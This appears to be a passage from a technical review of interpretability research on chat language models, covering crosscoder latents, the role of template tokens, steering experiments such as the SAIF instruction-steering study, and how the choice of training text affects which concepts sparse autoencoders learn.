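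He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *SAIF* that a direction derived from one phrasing of an instruction barely worked for a reworded version. They therefore wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese.

Instruction-following is also harder to score than refusal. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, but checking a length limit requires the whole reply. Counting relevant latents can't replace checking the replies. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, the number of latents specific to one software tool did not reliably predict whether steering would work.

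### Latents for particular requests

The best examples come from the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B. These are some of its chat-only latents:

| Latent | What it responds to | Share of its activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10925 | Requests for a summary | 50% |
| 54087 | Requests to rewrite or paraphrase | 59% |
| 69447 | The length of reply requested, most strongly a paragraph | 40% |
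| 4622 | Requests for a detailed answer | 93% |
| 58070 | Requests that leave out necessary information | 25% |
| 6583 | Questions that need information the model can't access | 39% |
| 2138 | Personal questions, especially about the model itself | 28% |

Minder and colleagues checked these interpretations with prompts that differed in only one respect. The summary latent reached 100.6 when the user asked for a summary of a passage and 16.7 when the user asked for a critique of it. Latent 4622 reached 82 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a "super short" one, and 0 for one that had to fit in one sentence. Latent 6583 reached 52 on a question about the current gold price and 0 on a question about what determines that price, so the subject alone doesn't activate it.

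Some of these concepts also appeared in the team's L1 crosscoder, which had one latent for the limits of the model's knowledge and another for questions about Gemma itself. Finding those two concepts therefore didn't depend on a single training run, although both crosscoders used the same training text.

The examples are few, were written by people who already had a hypothesis in mind, and show only when a latent is active. Minder and colleagues present steering results only for two refusal latents. Adding one of them to a question about making cheese made the model begin with a refusal, then give some advice. A similar test on the summary latent would show whether the model uses it to decide what to write.

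### What the template tokens carry

Of the chat-only latents, 40% respond mostly to template tokens. This is a large share, given that Gemma's template adds only about 11 tokens to a single exchange, less than 4% of a 300-token conversation. The template tokens between the request and the reply are a convenient place to store information about the request, because they can attend to all of it and every token of the reply can attend to them.

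Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter by combining the two models' activations at the middle layer:

$$h^{\text{template}}(t) = \begin{cases} h^{\text{chat}}(t) & \text{if } t \text{ is a template token} \\ h^{\text{base}}(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They ran the result through the chat model's later layers, as with their earlier hybrids. The KL divergence from the unmodified chat model was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens they measured. They left out the first token because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, where the chat activation was already in place.

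This matched or slightly beat the 50% reduction from the most chat-specific latents over the same nine tokens. Replacing the activations at a small share of positions therefore removes about half of the early difference between the models. The swap also works better early in the reply than later. The gap over those nine tokens was more than three times the gap over full responses before the swap, and about twice after it.

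Much of what chat training has changed by the middle layer therefore seems to affect the reply through template tokens. But a base model has had little or no training on the template, so its activations there may be unusual, and the swap may help partly by replacing them with normal ones. KL divergence also reflects every difference between the models, including tone and style. A more specific test of instruction-following would swap in template activations from a different request, such as one for a summary instead of a critique, and check which request the model follows.

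### Steering with fifteen latents

In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues go further and try to make a model carry out an instruction that is missing from its prompt. They apply SAEs from *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They don't mention the SAEs' training text, but both releases used pretraining text without any replies from a chat model.

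The method has three steps:

1. Run 800 pairs of prompts through the model, with and without the instruction.
2. Score each latent by the share of pairs in which it is active with the instruction and inactive without it.
3. Take the 15 latents with the highest scores, and add their directions to the activation at the last token of a prompt that lacks the instruction.

In the third step, each direction $d_i$ is scaled by $\mu_i$, the latent's average activation when it is active on prompts with the instruction:

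$$z' = z + \sum_{i=1}^{15} \mu_i\, d_i$$

GPT-4o-mini then graded the replies. Strict accuracy is the share of replies that fully followed the instruction. Loose accuracy also includes replies that contained the instruction's keywords but didn't fully follow it.

Steering Gemma 2 2B to translate into French never worked with the single best latent or with a latent whose top passages were about translation. Accuracy improved at around 10 latents, peaked at 15 (about 0.25 strict and 0.7 loose), and declined as the number approached 30. He, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts.

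That may be true, but adding 15 directions also changes the activation more than adding one. A fairer comparison would strengthen the single latent until it changed the activation by the same amount. The selected latents also weren't all obviously relevant, since the fifteenth mostly promoted programming terms.

Loose accuracy overstates how well the steering worked. One reply that passed the loose measure began "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French", which mentions the task without doing it. Strict accuracy was 0.23 when the latents were selected with the instruction after the text, and 0.14 with it before. Ordinary prompting appears to have scored 0.75 and 0.56, respectively. The paper reports strict accuracy above 30% across tasks, so French on the smallest model seems to be one of the weaker cases.

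The choice of layer raises a further doubt. Steering worked best at the last layer. One layer earlier, loose accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.33, and before that the model mostly produced repetitive, irrelevant text. After the last layer, the model only normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ to score each possible next token. Ignoring the normalisation, adding a steering vector $v$ gives

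$$W_U(z + v) = W_U z + W_U v$$

The second term is a fixed bonus for certain words, such as "French". The model may then write those words and respond to its own text as if it were an instruction. This kind of steering can produce some correct translations, but it reveals little about how a chat model follows a user's instruction.

### Steering latents for template tokens

Li and colleagues steered latents that activate on the chat template. They used 1,000 instructions to find the most active latent for each special token, then strengthened some of these latents while the models answered ten other prompts. The chosen latent in Qwen2.5-7B activates on the token that opens a turn and on the word "user", while the one in Llama-3.1-8B activates on the token that opens a turn's header.

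They report that moderate amplification made replies more relevant and engaging, while strong amplification led to repetition, invented facts and unexpected changes of language. Qwen's replies improved at strengths of 25 to 75 on a trivia question and 50 to 100 on a request for a cover letter. Llama's useful range was only about 15 to 25.

This is weak evidence that the latents improve reasoning or instruction-following. Li and colleagues show outputs for three of the ten prompts, without quality scores or a comparison with other latents. The steered replies were often longer, but not necessarily better. When asked how a hammer differs from a magnet, Qwen gave essentially the same answer with and without steering, but the steered answer had more explanation and a numbered list. Steering with a random direction of the same size would show whether the choice of latent mattered.

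The ranges for Qwen and Llama may also differ because the two latents activate at different scales. The Qwen latent's peak activation averaged about 40 on the turn-opening token, compared with 4.4 for the Llama latent on its own token. A strength of 50 is therefore close to normal for Qwen, while 15 is more than three times the normal level for Llama.

These latents are also unlikely to represent the instruction. In a single exchange, the word "user" comes before the request, and a left-to-right transformer can't use later text to compute an earlier activation. A latent active on "user" can therefore mark the structure of the conversation, but it can't encode the request that follows. The template tokens after the request are a better place to look.

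### What this means for training text

An SAE that was never trained on template tokens probably won't isolate latents like those in the crosscoder, because a latent that is active mainly on template tokens does almost nothing to lower the loss on web pages. This is an inference, since none of the studies here trained matching SAEs with and without the template and then looked for a summary latent.

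The closest direct evidence comes from refusal. The web-trained SAE for Qwen lacked a clear latent for the end of a harmful request, even though its training text was in the chat template. So, at least for refusal, putting web pages inside a template is not enough, and the template's tokens have to follow the kinds of request the researcher wants to study.

Li and colleagues also varied the training text directly, comparing SAEs trained on the Pile with SAEs trained on conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on conversations cut the ReLU SAEs' reconstruction error on special tokens by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on the layer. The lower error doesn't show which concepts gained a latent.

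The Pile-trained SAEs also had latents active on special tokens. On Llama's header-opening token, the strongest latent's activation averaged 7.1, compared with 4.4 in the SAE trained on separate conversations. So a latent that is active on a template token doesn't show that the SAE can distinguish one instruction from another.

Minder and colleagues found another hint in a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same layer of Gemma without the chat template. Only 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both be responsible, but they didn't test either one. Many chat-only latents in L1 crosscoders are also false positives, so comparing the two percentages is rough at best.

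Prompts in the correct template might be enough for most of the latents in the table, since these respond to the request or to the template tokens after it. Rollouts matter more for latents like the one that activates after a refusal.

*SAIF* shows that web text can be enough for an SAE to learn some concepts. Its base-model SAE for Gemma 2 2B had latents for translation and for French, which are both common on the web. One of these latents also activated on a written request to translate a sentence into French. An SAE trained on web text is more likely to lack latents for how a chat model uses such a request to plan its reply.

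Some researchers still train SAEs for chat models only on web text. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained its SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenWebText and used SAE features to predict how well a model's abilities transfer between domains. Web text may be adequate for that purpose, but it would be a poor starting point for studying requested length or missing information.

To test this directly, a researcher could train several SAEs on one chat model, using the same conversations with and without the template, and with and without replies. Each version would need several random seeds. The researcher could then use pairs of prompts, like Minder and colleagues' summary and critique, to see which SAEs have a latent that separates the two prompts in a pair.
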